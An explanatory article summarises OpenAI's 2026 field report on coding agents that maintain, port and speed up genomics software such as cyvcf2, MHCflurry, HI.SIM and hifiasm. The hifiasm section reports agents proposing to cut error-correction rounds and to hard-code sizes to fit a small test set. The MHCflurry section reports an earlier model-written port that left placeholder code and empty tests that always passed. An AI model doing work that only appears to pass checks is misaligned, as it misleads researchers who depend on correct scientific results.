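# OpenAI's field report on AI coding agents in scientific computing

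## What the report is and the software problem it addresses

*Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, by Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues, is a field report that OpenAI published on 28 July 2026. It collects eight accounts by scientists and engineers who used coding agents to repair, speed up, rewrite or extend research software. A coding agent is a language model in a program that lets it read, edit, run and test code over many steps toward a goal. Most of the software comes from genomics, the study of an organism's complete DNA. The clearest exception is a statistics package that economists use in marketing research.

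Three of the 21 authors (Jeremy Li, Suyash Shringarpure and Andrew Ho) work at OpenAI. Most of the others work at universities, research institutes such as the Garvan Institute and Helmholtz Munich, or companies including NVIDIA and the workflow-software firm Seqera. Jeremy Li and Ho conceived and coordinated the study and wrote the first draft. OpenAI staff also wrote or co-wrote three of the eight case studies (on the programs hifiasm, HI.SIM and bayesm).

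The eight groups had already done their projects, each in its own way, when Li and colleagues asked them to write up the work under common headings: the scientific problem, the part that people played, the evidence they required before accepting a result, the outcome, and what went wrong. The coordinators then standardised the accounts, checked them for internal consistency and looked at some of the public code and data, but they did not reproduce every benchmark or validate every result. The figures for speed, agreement and error are therefore those the groups reported, and each group is responsible for its own. The Decoder's press summary, *AI coding agents can modernize research software*, cautions that eight accounts by participants are not a representative study.

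### Why research software decays

A program can stop working even if nobody changes it, because the programming language, operating system and other people's libraries it depends on all change. A new release drops a function that the program calls, or a library it needs no longer installs on current machines, and someone has to adapt the code. Universities, unlike software companies, often have nobody assigned to this work. Research tools usually begin as code for one paper or grant, written by a few students or postdocs who then move on to other posts. If the method proves useful, other laboratories keep building on the code for years. Li and colleagues describe the outcome as prototypes that became shared infrastructure without being designed for it.

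Academic researchers have little career incentive to correct this. Mangul, Mosqueiro and colleagues (2019), in *Challenges and recommendations to improve the installability and archival stability*, point out that funding, hiring and promotion favour publishing new software over maintaining existing tools, and that developers can lose funding for even the most widely used tools. Rewriting an old tool may bring even less credit. The laboratory Henlab translates established scientific programs into Rust, a compiled language designed to run fast and prevent memory errors. Its post *Why are we translating code to Rust?* (2026) calls such translation "a thankless task that is near impossible to fund".

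Neglecting software is expensive in genomics. Over the last 10 to 15 years, the price of sequencing has fallen much faster than the price of analysing the data, so computing time and the labour of running the software take a growing share of project budgets. Bad code can also produce incorrect scientific results. Li and colleagues cite a faulty radiation routine in a NASA climate model of Mars and data-analysis errors that invalidated findings about microbes in cancer.

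The report cites two earlier studies to show the size of the problem. For *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution* (2022), Trisovic, Lau and colleagues collected 9,078 scripts in the statistical language R from Harvard Dataverse, a public repository where researchers deposit the data and code behind their papers. The team ran the scripts in a clean computing environment under three versions of R, with up to an hour for each script, and counted a script as successful if it ran under any version. On the first run, 74% failed. The team then used an automatic clean-up to remove file paths that existed only on the original researcher's computer, standardise the text encoding and install missing libraries, after which 56% still failed.

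The first-run rate is based on about 3,830 files, not all 9,078. Trisovic and colleagues left out every script that hit the time limit because it might have finished eventually. The 56% failure rate after the clean-up comes from the paper's abstract, but the results table shows 40% of scripts succeeding at that stage, which would put failures at about 60%. In the table, 56% is the success rate counting the better of each script's two runs. Most of the material came from social science. The team also could not tell what order the files in an analysis had to run in, which probably caused some of the failures.

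Mangul and colleagues tested software much closer to the eight cases. Students tried to install 98 published "omics" tools (programs for large-scale biological data such as genomes), each on a fresh virtual machine with a two-hour limit. When they followed the written instructions exactly, 57.1% of the tools failed. The students could then add missing components and edit the code, which took about 70 extra minutes on average, but they still could not install 27.6% of the 98. Mangul and colleagues also report that manual repair failed for 66% of the tools that had failed at first, but their other figures imply about half. Part of the problem was that the manuals listed only 3.9 commands on average, while an installation needed eight.

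A later study in ecology had similar results. In *Functional R code is rare in species distribution and abundance papers*, all the code ran for only 36 of 133 papers, or 27%. Outdated R packages stopped the code of 17 papers, a fault that a coding agent might well repair. Missing or misnamed files affected 45 papers, and an agent can't restore a file that the researchers never uploaded. Li and colleagues use the two older studies to estimate the researcher time saved, but neither study tested an agent on the failures it counted.

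### What a coding agent does

A chatbot answers with text, so the user has to copy out any code, run it and report back. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, defines agentic tools as those to which people can delegate multi-step tasks, because the tools can inspect files, run commands and create or modify files themselves. The two agentic tools that recur in the case studies are Codex, from OpenAI, and Claude Code, from its competitor Anthropic.

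Suppose a scientist wants a faster version of a slow program and gives an agent that goal and access to the program's source code. The agent reads the relevant files, writes new code and compiles it. If the compiler returns an error, the language model receives the error text and writes a correction. Once the code compiles, the agent runs it on test data and compares the output with that of the old program, the *reference implementation*. Any difference becomes input for the next round. The scripts and data used to run the program and compare the outputs are the *test harness*, and the degree to which the outputs agree is the *parity*. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), a survey, calls this kind of cycle a "closed generate–execute–feedback loop".

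In practice, a person is usually involved at some point in the loop. *Introducing RustQC* (Ewels, 2026) gives an example from one of the eight projects. Philip Ewels, who works at Seqera and had never written Rust, described what a tool should do. The model generated Rust code, ran the analysis and compared the outputs. Ewels then had to insist that the remaining differences mattered. He told the model to fix them and repeated the process.

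The loop depends on how good the comparison inside it is. Ewels (2026), in *rewrites.bio*, a companion post on principles for such projects, warns that coding assistants are good at generating code but unreliable at judging whether the code's output is correct. Researchers outside the eight projects have found much the same. Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, had general-purpose agents build the software for analysing experiments on flies. The agents struggled most when they had no pre-defined criterion and had to use their own scientific judgement to assess their current solution. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) says that the time bottleneck in the physical sciences has moved from writing code to verifying it.

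Task size also limited agents when the field report came out. Li and colleagues note that the best agents of July 2026 solved more than half of the roughly 100 long programming tasks in the DeepSWE benchmark. On FrontierSWE, a harder set, agents did not fully complete any of the five tasks that required an implementation from scratch.

### From a blood sample to a list of variants

Most of the eight programs belong to one chain of processing. For example, a laboratory extracts DNA from a patient's blood and runs it through a sequencing machine. The machine produces *reads*, which are stretches of sequence much shorter than a whole human chromosome, written in the letters A, C, G and T, with a quality score for each letter. Some machines produce short reads of a few hundred letters at most, and others produce long reads of many thousands. In a *paired-end* run, the machine reads each fragment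 of DNA from both ends. One human sample can yield hundreds of millions of short reads.

The laboratory first checks the raw reads and trims away poor-quality ends and adapters, the artificial sequences attached to each fragment during preparation. A program then finds where each read belongs in a reference genome, a step called *alignment*. Some reads fit several places about equally well, so the aligner also records a *mapping quality*, an estimate of how likely the position is to be correct. The aligned reads go into a *BAM file*, the standard compressed format, which may take up 10 gigabytes for one sample.

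*Quality control* (QC) programs then check the BAM file. They compute statistics such as the share of duplicate reads or how evenly the reads cover the genome, which help the laboratory find a faulty sample before it distorts the analysis. Finally, a *variant caller* searches for positions where the reads consistently differ from the reference genome. A variant may be one letter in place of another, or a few letters inserted or deleted. The program writes the variants it finds to a *VCF file*, another standard format, which researchers use for further analysis. A fixed chain of programs that turns raw data into results, like this one, is called a *pipeline*.

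RNA sequencing follows the same steps through quality control, but usually ends with a table of the number of reads on each gene, which indicates how active the gene is. Alignment is harder for RNA because cells cut segments out of it and join the rest, so a single read may match two separate stretches of the genome.

All the programs in the case studies except bayesm, the marketing package, relate to steps in this chain. STAR, which was rewritten as rustar-aligner, aligns RNA reads. RustQC computes quality statistics from BAM files, and cyvcf2 reads and writes VCF files. HI.SIM simulates reads from a given genome, while HelixForge inserts known mutations into real reads so that developers can test variant callers. Hifiasm assembles a new genome from overlapping long reads, without using a reference genome. Once the variants are known, MHCflurry predicts which protein fragments, including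 those that carry a tumour's mutations, a cell will display to the immune system.

### Six kinds of project

Li and colleagues sort the work into six kinds, ordered roughly from narrowest to widest in scope. Maintenance and packaging updates how people install, test and release the software without changing the scientific code. Targeted optimisation makes selected parts of an existing program faster. A compatibility migration moves a program from one software framework to another without changing its released behaviour. Translation ports a tool to a different programming language. A performance-oriented rewrite also changes the algorithms or the architecture. The widest kind covers new tools and new methods. One contribution may span several kinds. For example, the rustar-aligner account also describes two new libraries, svb for data compression and kuva for plotting.

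The table lists the agent or model for each case. The field report names none for cyvcf2 or RustQC, so those two entries come from other sources. OpenAI's *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (2026), a web announcement with the same title as the report, lists GPT-5.5 for cyvcf2. Seqera's *AI & Provenance*, a page in RustQC's documentation, credits "primarily Claude (Anthropic) and Seqera AI". Seqera AI is Seqera's own assistant.

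| Software | What it does | Kind of change | Agent or model |
|---|---|---|---|
| cyvcf2 | Reads and writes VCF files | Maintenance: new build and release system | GPT-5.5 |
| HI.SIM | Simulates sequencing reads | Targeted optimisation | GPT-5.2, then GPT-5.6 |
| hifiasm | Assembles genomes from long reads | Targeted optimisation | GPT-5.5 |
| MHCflurry | Predicts which protein fragments cells display to T cells | Migration from TensorFlow to PyTorch, two neural-network libraries | Claude Code and Codex |
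| bayesm | Fits Bayesian statistical models | Translation to Rust, then new methods | Codex with GPT-5.2 |
| rustar-aligner | Aligns RNA reads | Translation of STAR to Rust; svb and kuva are new | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 |
| RustQC | Computes quality statistics from aligned RNA reads | Rewrite that merges 15 tools | Claude and Seqera AI |
| HelixForge | Inserts known mutations into real reads | Redesign for graphics processors | GPT-5.5 Pro and Codex |

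The last column does not quite match OpenAI's announcement, which counts five projects that used Codex alone and three that used "a combination of Codex and Claude Code". Five rows do list only OpenAI products, and of the other three projects, MHCflurry did combine the two agents. But the rustar-aligner group used Claude Code throughout, according to the field report's appendix, and Seqera does not mention Codex in connection with RustQC. Codex may have been used in the smaller rewrites that the RustQC account also covers, for which it names no agent. Even so, two of the most extensive projects in an OpenAI publication seem to have run mainly on a competitor's models. Li and colleagues say that the results are not direct comparisons of models or agents.

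### Three kinds of acceptance test

Every group had to decide what evidence would show that the new code was good enough. The strictest standard, which the HI.SIM project used, is *byte-identical* output, which means that the old and new programs must write files that match byte for byte when given the same input. A computer can check this quickly and without human judgment. But many sound programs would fail the test for harmless reasons. For example, when a read fits two places equally well, STAR picks one at random as the main position, and two numerical libraries may round the same sum differently in the last decimal place.

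Other groups therefore asked for agreement within a *tolerance*, the largest numerical difference from the reference that still counts as agreement. The MHCflurry group compared the old and new versions' predictions this way on a fixed set of inputs. An exact match was impossible for bayesm because its methods draw random numbers. Each average in the new program's results had to be within a quarter of a standard deviation of the old program's average, using the standard deviation from the reference results. A group needs to set its tolerance before looking at the results, because otherwise it could choose one large enough to accept almost any difference.

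Both tests require an old program whose output is worth matching. When a project adds a new method, or the old program has known flaws, a group can test the software on data with a known answer. It simulates data from chosen values, or inserts mutations at recorded positions, and checks whether the software recovers them. The bayesm group tested its added methods on simulated data, and the HelixForge group compared the mutation frequencies it had requested with those it observed in the edited reads. But simulated reads only approximate the errors of a real sequencing machine, and Li and colleagues report that real data repeatedly exposed edge cases missing from the simulated sets.

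Not every case fits one of these types. The hifiasm project measured assembly quality indirectly, using the order of reads in the finished assembly, on *held-out data*, test data kept from the agent while it developed its changes. The cyvcf2 maintainers relied on the package's existing tests. Plots from kuva have no reference to match, so its developer looked at every one. Li and colleagues found that the burden of checking grew the more software a project touched and the more it altered scientific behaviour.

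## Updating old packages without changing their results (cyvcf2 and MHCflurry)

Two of the eight projects replaced outdated technology in a package while trying to keep its scientific results the same. Cyvcf2 needed a new build and release process. MHCflurry had to switch to a new neural-network library and still give the same predictions, which was much harder.

### A new build system for cyvcf2

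Cyvcf2 lets Python programs read and write VCF files quickly. Its speed comes from htslib, a C library for sequencing data. Cyvcf2 wraps htslib in code written in Cython, a Python-like language that translates into C. Around mid-2025, the open-source software tracker ecosyste.ms counted about 87,000 downloads of cyvcf2 in a month and 45 packages that depended on it.

Python can't run cyvcf2 straight from its source files because part of the package is C code. A *build system* first has to translate the Cython file into C, compile the result, link it to htslib and pack everything into an installable file called a *wheel*. Each wheel fits one version of Python on one operating system and one type of processor, so a single release needs dozens. A user whose machine matches none of the wheels must compile the package from source, which requires a C compiler and several libraries.

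All of these parts have changed since cyvcf2 appeared more than a decade ago. Brent Pedersen, the independent researcher who wrote the case study, notes that Python went from version 2.7 to 3.14 in that time, and that GitHub Actions, which now builds and tests the package automatically, did not exist at the start. Most of the project's recorded changes deal with dependencies and build problems. *CHANGES.md*, the copy of the cyvcf2 change log in the Linux distribution Debian, lists 15 releases up to version 0.31.1, and five of them contain only fixes to the build or automated testing. One of the five adapted the build to version 2.0 of NumPy, Python's main numerical library, and another fixed the wheels for Macs with ARM processors.

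Geneparse, another Python genetics package, stopped requiring cyvcf2 because installing the latest version broke the build in many environments, according to pgxcentre's *Releases*.

Python's rules for building packages also changed. Most projects once relied on a tool called setuptools and a setup.py script. *A modern build-backend for CPython C/C++/Fortran/Cython extensions* describes newer standards that let developers write other build tools without inheriting setuptools' "complex legacy". A project can now also declare which software its build needs, and the installer fetches it. A developer who mainly works on genetics has little reason to follow these changes, but a recent language model's training data probably includes a good deal about them.

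The cyvcf2 project used an agent to prepare two *pull requests*, which are proposed changes that maintainers can inspect, discuss and merge. One made minor changes to the existing build and the other replaced much of it. Few volunteers would write two solutions to a packaging problem just to give others a choice, but with an agent the second took little extra work. The maintainers merged only the larger pull request. It introduced scikit-build-core, a tool for building Python modules with CMake, which is a widely used system for compiling C and C++ code. It also updated the package's list of dependencies, its automated tests and its release process. The VCF-handling code was not supposed to change.

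The maintainers did not know scikit-build-core well, which made the larger change harder to judge. They had both people and other agents review the code, and the reviewers found several small checks to add and other ways to make the build more robust. Pedersen says that human guidance determined the final design.

The main evidence that cyvcf2 still worked correctly was its existing test suite, which people had written before the agent started. The automated system could build the package the new way and run those same tests, so a maintainer could check whether it still read VCF files correctly without understanding every line of the new configuration. Tests the agent had written along with the change would have been weaker evidence, because the agent could have built the same misunderstandings into both.

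Even good tests can miss a build fault. For example, a new build might leave out libcurl, the library that cyvcf2 uses to open files over the internet. Tests on local files would all still pass, and only users who keep their data in cloud storage would notice.

Pedersen expects the new build to reduce maintenance but doesn't estimate how many hours it has saved or will save. Version 0.33.0 was the first release with the change. By November 2026, the *cyvcf2* page on the Python Package Index offered version 0.35.0, with 37 wheels for Linux and macOS covering Python 3.9 to 3.14 and PyPy, an alternative implementation of Python. The package still used scikit-build-core and still accepted an old setting that developers used to control the Cython step. It has no wheel for Windows, and the instructions describe installation there as experimental.

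### Pedersen on scripting and care

Pedersen also recommends that genomics software offer a *scripting interface*, which lets users put small pieces of code inside a tool. Command-line tools usually offer a fixed list of options instead, and a long list overwhelms people. Writing as brentp on a personal blog, Pedersen suggests that scripting could give finer control than 200 command-line options. A biologist could ask a language model for a script that finds people with two different rare variants in the same gene, one on each copy, without first learning the name of every data field. Slivar, Pedersen's tool for filtering variants, already accepts scripts written in JavaScript.

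This would spare the maintainer from adding an option for every request, but the user would have to check the code. A mistaken filter can silently discard the variant a clinician is looking for, and the tool's own tests won't cover a script that a model has just written. Pedersen answers that such a script can be simple enough for a person to read and modify.

The brentp blog also describes building htsvcf, a pair of libraries for handling VCF files with JavaScript. Pedersen wrote none of the code by hand and used about 50 focused prompts over a couple of weeks, mostly with GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. For each feature, Pedersen had the model draft a plan, checked it for flaws, let the agent write the code and tests, and then reviewed the changes.

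In the field report, Pedersen predicts that people will eventually stop reading source code, as they have stopped reading the machine code that compilers produce. As of mid-2026, however, Pedersen considers "care for the software process" the most important thing left to people. Developers normally learn what a program should do while building it, and they lose that chance if an agent writes everything all at once. Pedersen warns that the result may pass its tests and do well in benchmarks but still be "a net negative on the community".

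### What MHCflurry predicts

Cells constantly cut their proteins into short fragments called peptides. MHC class I molecules carry some of these peptides to the cell's surface, where T cells can inspect them. If a peptide comes from a virus or a mutated tumour protein, the T cells may attack the cell. A group designing a personal cancer vaccine therefore wants to know which of a tumour's mutated peptides will reach the surface.

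MHCflurry uses neural networks to predict this. One set of networks estimates *affinity*, which is how strongly a peptide binds to a particular MHC molecule. Another estimates *processing*, which covers steps such as whether the cell would cut the peptide out of its protein. A third model combines the two into a *presentation* score. The software also gives percentile ranks, which compare each prediction with those for other peptides. MHC genes differ greatly between people, and each version of a gene is called an *allele*. OpenVax's *Introduction and setup*, an older edition of the package's manual, gives the number of supported alleles as about 14,000.

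The developers started MHCflurry in 2015 because the standard predictors were slow and closed-source, and other researchers could not retrain them on new data. They wrote its networks with Keras, a library for defining a network's layers that relies on a second library, the *backend*, for the arithmetic. The first backend was Theano. In 2017 the developers switched to Google's TensorFlow, a few months before Theano's makers announced that they would stop maintaining it.

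TensorFlow 2.0 changed how programs run by default in 2019, and MHCflurry could not easily adapt. Its developers stayed on version 1 until 2020, then moved to version 2 in a compatibility mode that imitated the old behaviour. Li and colleagues say the developers did not try to keep up with newer releases after that. Release notes reproduced by Safety, a software-security site, show somewhat more activity. A later release dropped the compatibility mode and required TensorFlow 2.12 or newer. The next one had to block TensorFlow 2.16, and two more added support for 2.16 and 2.17, with help from outside contributors.

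Most open-source neural-network research had moved to PyTorch. The MHCflurry developers wanted to replace TensorFlow and Keras with PyTorch, but their users needed the package's predictions to stay the same.

### Why two identical-looking networks disagree

A trained neural network consists of a sequence of layers and a large set of numbers, the *weights*, which are set during training. Recreating the layers in PyTorch and copying the weights should give the same predictions. In practice, the copies looked right but gave slightly different numbers. Earlier attempts by both people and agents had failed for this reason.

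The developers name padding as one cause. A *convolution* slides a short window of weights along a sequence, multiplies each weight by the corresponding value and adds the products. The window may extend past the ends of the sequence, in which case the software pads the sequence with zeros, but libraries differ in where they put these zeros.

Suppose the input is 2, 4, 6, 8 and the window holds the weights 1, 2, 1 and moves two places at a time. The first window fits over 2, 4, 6, but the next one starts at 6 and needs a fifth value. With its "same" padding setting, TensorFlow adds a single zero at the end. PyTorch does not offer that setting for windows that skip places, so a programmer might tell it to add one zero at each end instead:

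| Version | First window | Result | Second window | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow, "same" padding | 2, 4, 6 | 2 + 8 + 6 = 16 | 6, 8, 0 | 6 + 16 + 0 = 22 |
| PyTorch, one zero at each end | 0, 2, 4 | 0 + 4 + 4 = 8 | 4, 6, 8 | 4 + 12 + 8 = 24 |

Both versions use the same weights and input and return two numbers, so the next layer accepts either result without an error. If that layer averages the two numbers, it gets 19 from TensorFlow and 16 from PyTorch. The difference carries through the rest of the network and produces a plausible but wrong prediction.

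Other default settings can cause the same trouble. *Batch normalisation*, for example, divides values by the square root of their variance. To avoid dividing by zero, Keras first adds 0.001 to the variance, while PyTorch adds 0.00001. If the variance is 0.01, the two results differ by about 5%.

Some differences remain even when all the settings match. Neural networks usually store numbers with about seven significant digits. At that precision, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because rounding drops the 1. Subtracting first gives the correct answer, 1. TensorFlow and PyTorch may add long lists of numbers in different orders, so the last digits of their results may differ. The developers therefore accepted results that matched within a tolerance rather than exactly.

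The third source of error was plain mistakes in the port. For instance, Keras stores the weights of a fully connected layer with one row for each input, while PyTorch stores them with one row for each output, so code that copies the weights has to swap rows and columns. If the layer has as many inputs as outputs, code that skips the swap still runs, but it puts every weight off the diagonal in the wrong place.

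### The abandoned port of 2025

Sergey Feldman, one of the three people behind the case study, first tried to move MHCflurry to PyTorch with AI in January 2025. He used aider, an early open-source tool for coding with language models from the command line, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The modest first goal of his pull request, *Torch support part 1* (sergeyf, 2025), was to run the example from MHCflurry's introductory page, with three peptides and two alleles, and get the same output as before.

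The recorded changes show how slow the work was. When the existing code called a function that the new PyTorch object lacked, the model proposed one repair after another. Several of its messages end by telling the user to rerun the test, which current coding agents do themselves.

After about 200 recorded changes, Feldman asked for a review. He explained the number by saying he had learned "how incredibly naive AI-code generation is" without constant questioning and demands for more tests. Li and colleagues present this as his closing remark, but it appears in the pull request's opening post of 12 January.

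Eight days later, Feldman posted a list, written by o1, of what the new affinity predictor still lacked. The predictor used only the first network for each allele, although the original combined predictions from several. Its percentile function was a placeholder that returned 50.0. Six of the tests were empty, so they passed automatically. The effort successfully ported one component of MHCflurry, but Feldman then gave up.

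Feldman thinks the task was "practically impossible until Opus 4.5 (or its equivalent GPT model)". He believes the models were the main limit because their errors accumulated too fast, and that a better tool around them would probably not have helped. Pedersen similarly says htsvcf "was not possible prior to these models", but also credits progress in command-line coding tools. The MHCflurry history doesn't show whether better models or better tools made the difference, because by 2026 the developers had both, and had also added a second agent and a stricter test.

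### Two agents in turn

The successful migration ran from late January to mid-March 2026 and changed nearly 10,000 lines of code in about 130 files. The developers began with Claude Code alone, but small numerical errors remained after a long effort. They then added Codex. One agent wrote code while the other reviewed it, and the developers swapped the roles whenever progress stalled. The developers decided what would count as success, built a small validation dataset and directed the work.

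The developers believe the pairing helped because the two agents found different errors. This is plausible, since different companies trained the underlying models. But they did not test other arrangements, such as using a second copy of Claude Code as the reviewer. They also added Codex after Claude Code had done much of the work, so more time and more human questioning may explain part of the improvement.

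The reviews also sometimes led the writing agent to add code that the project did not need, which introduced new bugs. The agents moved routine code across dozens of files very well but left subtle errors in it. The developers say that bringing the predictions close to the originals took a great deal of human questioning and checking. In cyvcf2, where an outside agent also reviewed the work, most disputes could be settled with the existing tests, but in MHCflurry they had to be settled by comparing the new predictions with the old ones.

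### Checking against the released models

The developers wrote a loader that reads the published TensorFlow-era weights into the PyTorch version without changing them. With the same weights in both versions, any difference in predictions larger than rounding error had to come from the code. Newly trained networks would have given different predictions anyway, because training involves random choices, and nobody could have told a harmless difference from a bug.

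They then compared the two versions on 315 combinations of allele and peptide, with acceptance limits on both relative and absolute differences. MHCflurry gives affinity in nanomolar, and a lower number means stronger binding. An absolute limit alone would be a poor test, because a gap of 5 nanomolar matters if the original prediction was 10 but hardly at all if it was 20,000. A relative limit works poorly for scores close to zero, where a tiny gap can be a large percentage. The new version met the limits for affinity, processing and presentation, and for their percentile ranks.

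A wrong padding rule would probably have shown up in many of the 315 comparisons. A fault that affects only unusual peptide lengths or a few rare alleles could have been missed, depending on which combinations the developers chose. They describe the permitted error as "very small", but the case study doesn't include the figure or the list of combinations.

The comparison also didn't test the code for training new models, which the agents had moved to PyTorch too. That move could have introduced mistakes, for example because Keras and PyTorch choose different random starting weights by default. A mistake in the training code would not change predictions from the released weights and would affect only researchers who train MHCflurry on their own data.

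The new version was released as MHCflurry 2.2.0, after a release candidate (a trial version) that piwheels' *mhcflurry* dates to 13 March 2026. According to the project's introductory page, mirrored on the code-hosting site GitLink, the new version would give "equivalent predictions" and existing workflows should need no changes. The page also lists a higher minimum Python version, 3.10 instead of 3.9, and a requirement for version 2.0 or later of pandas, a library for handling tables, so users with older installations did have to update. The developers report that users adopted the release smoothly.

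### Faster training and the state of version 2.3.0

After the migration, the developers used the same two-agent method to speed up training. They report that the most demanding step, fitting a large collection of affinity networks, now takes about an hour instead of about a week on a machine with eight Nvidia A100 graphics processors.

That is a speed-up of roughly 170 times, but the developers do not say what hardware the week-long run used. Moving from one processor to eight would normally explain a factor of eight at most. The package's page on the Python Package Index, *MHC Binding Predictor*, describes some of the other changes. Version 2.3.0 keeps the training data in the graphics processor's memory throughout a run, whereas earlier versions copied over each small batch separately. It also chooses the number of parallel jobs to suit the machine. Users can turn on a less precise number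 format for more speed, but this may slightly change the networks they train.

Version 2.3.0 also adds a command that compares newly trained models with the public ones. Researchers can use it to check the results of training, which the 315 combinations did not cover. This version does not change the published models. It had reached its sixth release candidate in July 2026, and it is unclear from the package's public pages whether a final version has followed.

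## Speeding up existing programs (HI.SIM and hifiasm)

Faster training for MHCflurry came after its migration, but two other projects aimed only at speed. OpenAI staff had agents make the read simulator HI.SIM and the genome assembler hifiasm faster without making their results worse. HI.SIM's running time fell by 31%. Hifiasm's fell by 25% on simulated reads but only 15% on real human reads.

### Small savings in HI.SIM

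HI.SIM consists of two tools written in C. HImodel builds a statistical model of read lengths and sequencing errors from a set of reads. HIsim then uses this model to simulate reads by copying stretches of a genome and adding errors.

Andrew Ho worked on the program as part of a collaboration between OpenAI and the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research centre. Ho gave GPT-5.2 a single prompt to find, implement and benchmark optimisations of any kind, and later ran a second pass with GPT-5.6. The agent kept the simulation method and removed unnecessary work from operations that the program repeats millions of times, as three of the changes show.

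The first concerns division, which takes a processor several times as long as multiplication. HI.SIM repeated divisions inside the loop that adds errors to a read. If a loop divides by the same number at each of 15,000 letters, the program can calculate the reciprocal once, before the loop starts, and multiply by it instead. This is slightly risky because of rounding. In standard double-precision arithmetic, 49 × (1/49) gives 0.9999999999999999. A difference that small could change whether a random number falls above or below the threshold for adding an error. An extra error might use up more random numbers and so change all the reads that follow.

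The agent also changed how HI.SIM copies sequence. The old code copied one letter at a time, and the processor had to load each letter, store it, move to the next position and check whether the stretch had ended. The new code calls memcpy, a standard C function that copies a whole block and can move 16 or more letters per instruction. About 1% of letters in the benchmarks were errors, so each call could copy the roughly 100 letters between errors.

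The third change speeds up writing. HIsim saves reads in FASTA, a text format with a header line and a sequence for each read. It used to write them with many small calls to fprintf, a C function that interprets a formatting instruction on every call. The agent's version assembles the header, the sequence and the record of errors in memory and writes them in fewer, larger pieces. It also enlarges the buffer where output collects before the program hands it to the operating system, because every handover interrupts the program. For example, writing 240 megabytes takes about 60,000 handovers in 4-kilobyte portions and 240 in 1-megabyte portions.

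The other changes were similar. The program now reuses memory from one read to the next, and it no longer copies the genome when a simulated chromosome set has no mutations. These savings fit Qin's (2026) view in *LLM-assisted development of Rust for high-performance bioinformatics software* that the main bottlenecks in such software are increasingly input and output, compression and memory allocation, rather than algorithms alone.

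GPT-5.2's changes cut the running time by 23.72%, and GPT-5.6's cut it by another 9.5%. The two figures don't add up to 33.22% because the second applies only to the time that was left. After the first pass the program needed 0.7628 of its original time, and after the second it needed 0.905 of that:

0.7628 × 0.905 = 0.690

The total reduction is therefore 30.97%, which makes the program about 1.45 times as fast.

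### Benchmarks written by the agent

The agent also wrote the benchmarks and the checks for unwanted changes in the output. Li and colleagues describe HI.SIM as the only one of the eight projects with essentially no human intervention after the first prompt. The final benchmark suite had four workloads. *Coverage* is the average number of reads that include each position in the genome, so multiplying it by the genome's length gives the amount of sequence to simulate.

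| Genome | Length in letters | Coverage | Sequence simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 50,000 | 1,000× | 50 million letters |
| Synthetic | 2 million | 120× | 240 million letters |
| *E. coli*, a bacterium | about 4.6 million | 80× | about 370 million letters |
| Baker's yeast | about 12 million | 50× | about 600 million letters |

Ho added up the median running times of the four workloads, so the slowest workloads count most. If running time is proportional to the amount of sequence, yeast accounts for nearly half of the total and the smallest genome for about 4%. Ho doesn't report results for each workload, so the gain on any one of them could be well above or below 31%.

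Requiring byte-identical output makes up for much of the weakness of agent-written tests, because the original program determines the correct answer. It also ruled out some shortcuts. For instance, the agent looked into other ways of generating random numbers, but a different generator would have produced different reads and failed the comparison.

The agent could still have picked inputs that never reach some part of the program. All four workloads used the same artificial error model, with reads averaging 15,000 letters, so none of them tested a model that HImodel had built from real reads. Varied inputs matter because ordinary reads don't expose every bug. They would not have exposed one that the agent fixed, in which the program miscalculated how much memory to add for reads with many inserted letters. It is unclear whether that mistake was in the original code or in the agent's new buffers.

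Ho recommends running a pass like this on scientific software before publication. Small local edits are easier for the original developers to accept than a redesign, although Ho concedes that bolder changes might have saved more time. The advice best suits programs like HI.SIM, where a computer can compare the old and new output exactly, which was harder to do for hifiasm.

### How hifiasm finds overlaps

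Hifiasm's developers designed it for PacBio's HiFi reads, which are typically 10,000 to 20,000 letters long, with fewer than 1% of the letters wrong. The program is popular, with about 116,000 downloads listed on its page in Anaconda's software package directory.

Without a reference genome, hifiasm has to put the reads in order by looking for pairs in which the end of one read matches the start of another. Take three very short reads:

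- GATTACAGG
- ACAGGTCCA
- TCCATTG

The first ends with ACAGG and the second starts with it. The second ends with TCCA, which starts the third. Joining them at these overlaps gives GATTACAGGTCCATTG.

Which reads overlap isn't known in advance, so the program has to search each read against all the others. A human genome at 30× coverage yields about 6 million reads of 15,000 letters, or some 19 trillion possible pairs. Aligning every pair in full would take far too long, so assemblers first look for short sequences that two reads share. *Chaining* links the shared sequences that occur in the same order in both reads, and only pairs with a good chain go on to a detailed alignment. This step computes the *edit distance*, the smallest number of single-letter changes, insertions and deletions needed to turn one sequence into the other. It also records where those differences are, which programmers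 call a *trace*.

Hifiasm then uses the overlaps to correct sequencing errors. If one read has a G where 20 overlapping reads have an A, the G is probably an error. If 10 reads have a G and 10 have an A, the person probably inherited a different letter from each parent, and hifiasm should keep both. By default, it runs three rounds of correction, then searches for overlaps again and builds the assembly from the corrected reads. Assembling a full human genome takes 6 to 8 hours.

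### Failed shortcuts and profiling

Suyash Shringarpure, who ran the project, saw it partly as a test of whether an agent could safely change a large program. Hifiasm has 178,086 lines of code in 59 C and C++ files. At first, the models got only the source code and a general request to make the program faster, and many of their proposals were poor.

One idea was to reduce the number of correction rounds. This saves time and may not make the assembly of a small, simple dataset worse, but in a large genome full of repeats, the remaining errors could hide real overlaps or blur the differences between the copies inherited from each parent. Another idea was to fix the size of data structures to suit the small test dataset. For example, if no read in that dataset overlaps more than 1,000 others, the agent might reserve space for exactly 1,000. A read from a common human repeat could overlap many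 more, and the program might then crash or overwrite other data.

Both proposals overfit the small test dataset by exploiting features that other data would not share. Cutting correction rounds also resembles what Qin calls "goal substitution in agentic loops", because the program finishes sooner by doing less of its job. Shringarpure dealt with these failures by adding detailed instructions to the prompt.

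The models also spent effort on code that hardly affected the total running time. If a function accounts for 4% of the running time, making it twice as fast saves only 2%. To prevent this, Shringarpure added *profiling* results, which show how much time a program spends in each of its parts. Hifiasm spent most of its time correcting reads, computing edit distances, generating traces and chaining overlaps, and GPT-5.5 then concentrated on those steps. It removed repeated calculations, rearranged how the program reads memory and added fast paths, which are quicker routes through the code for the most common cases.

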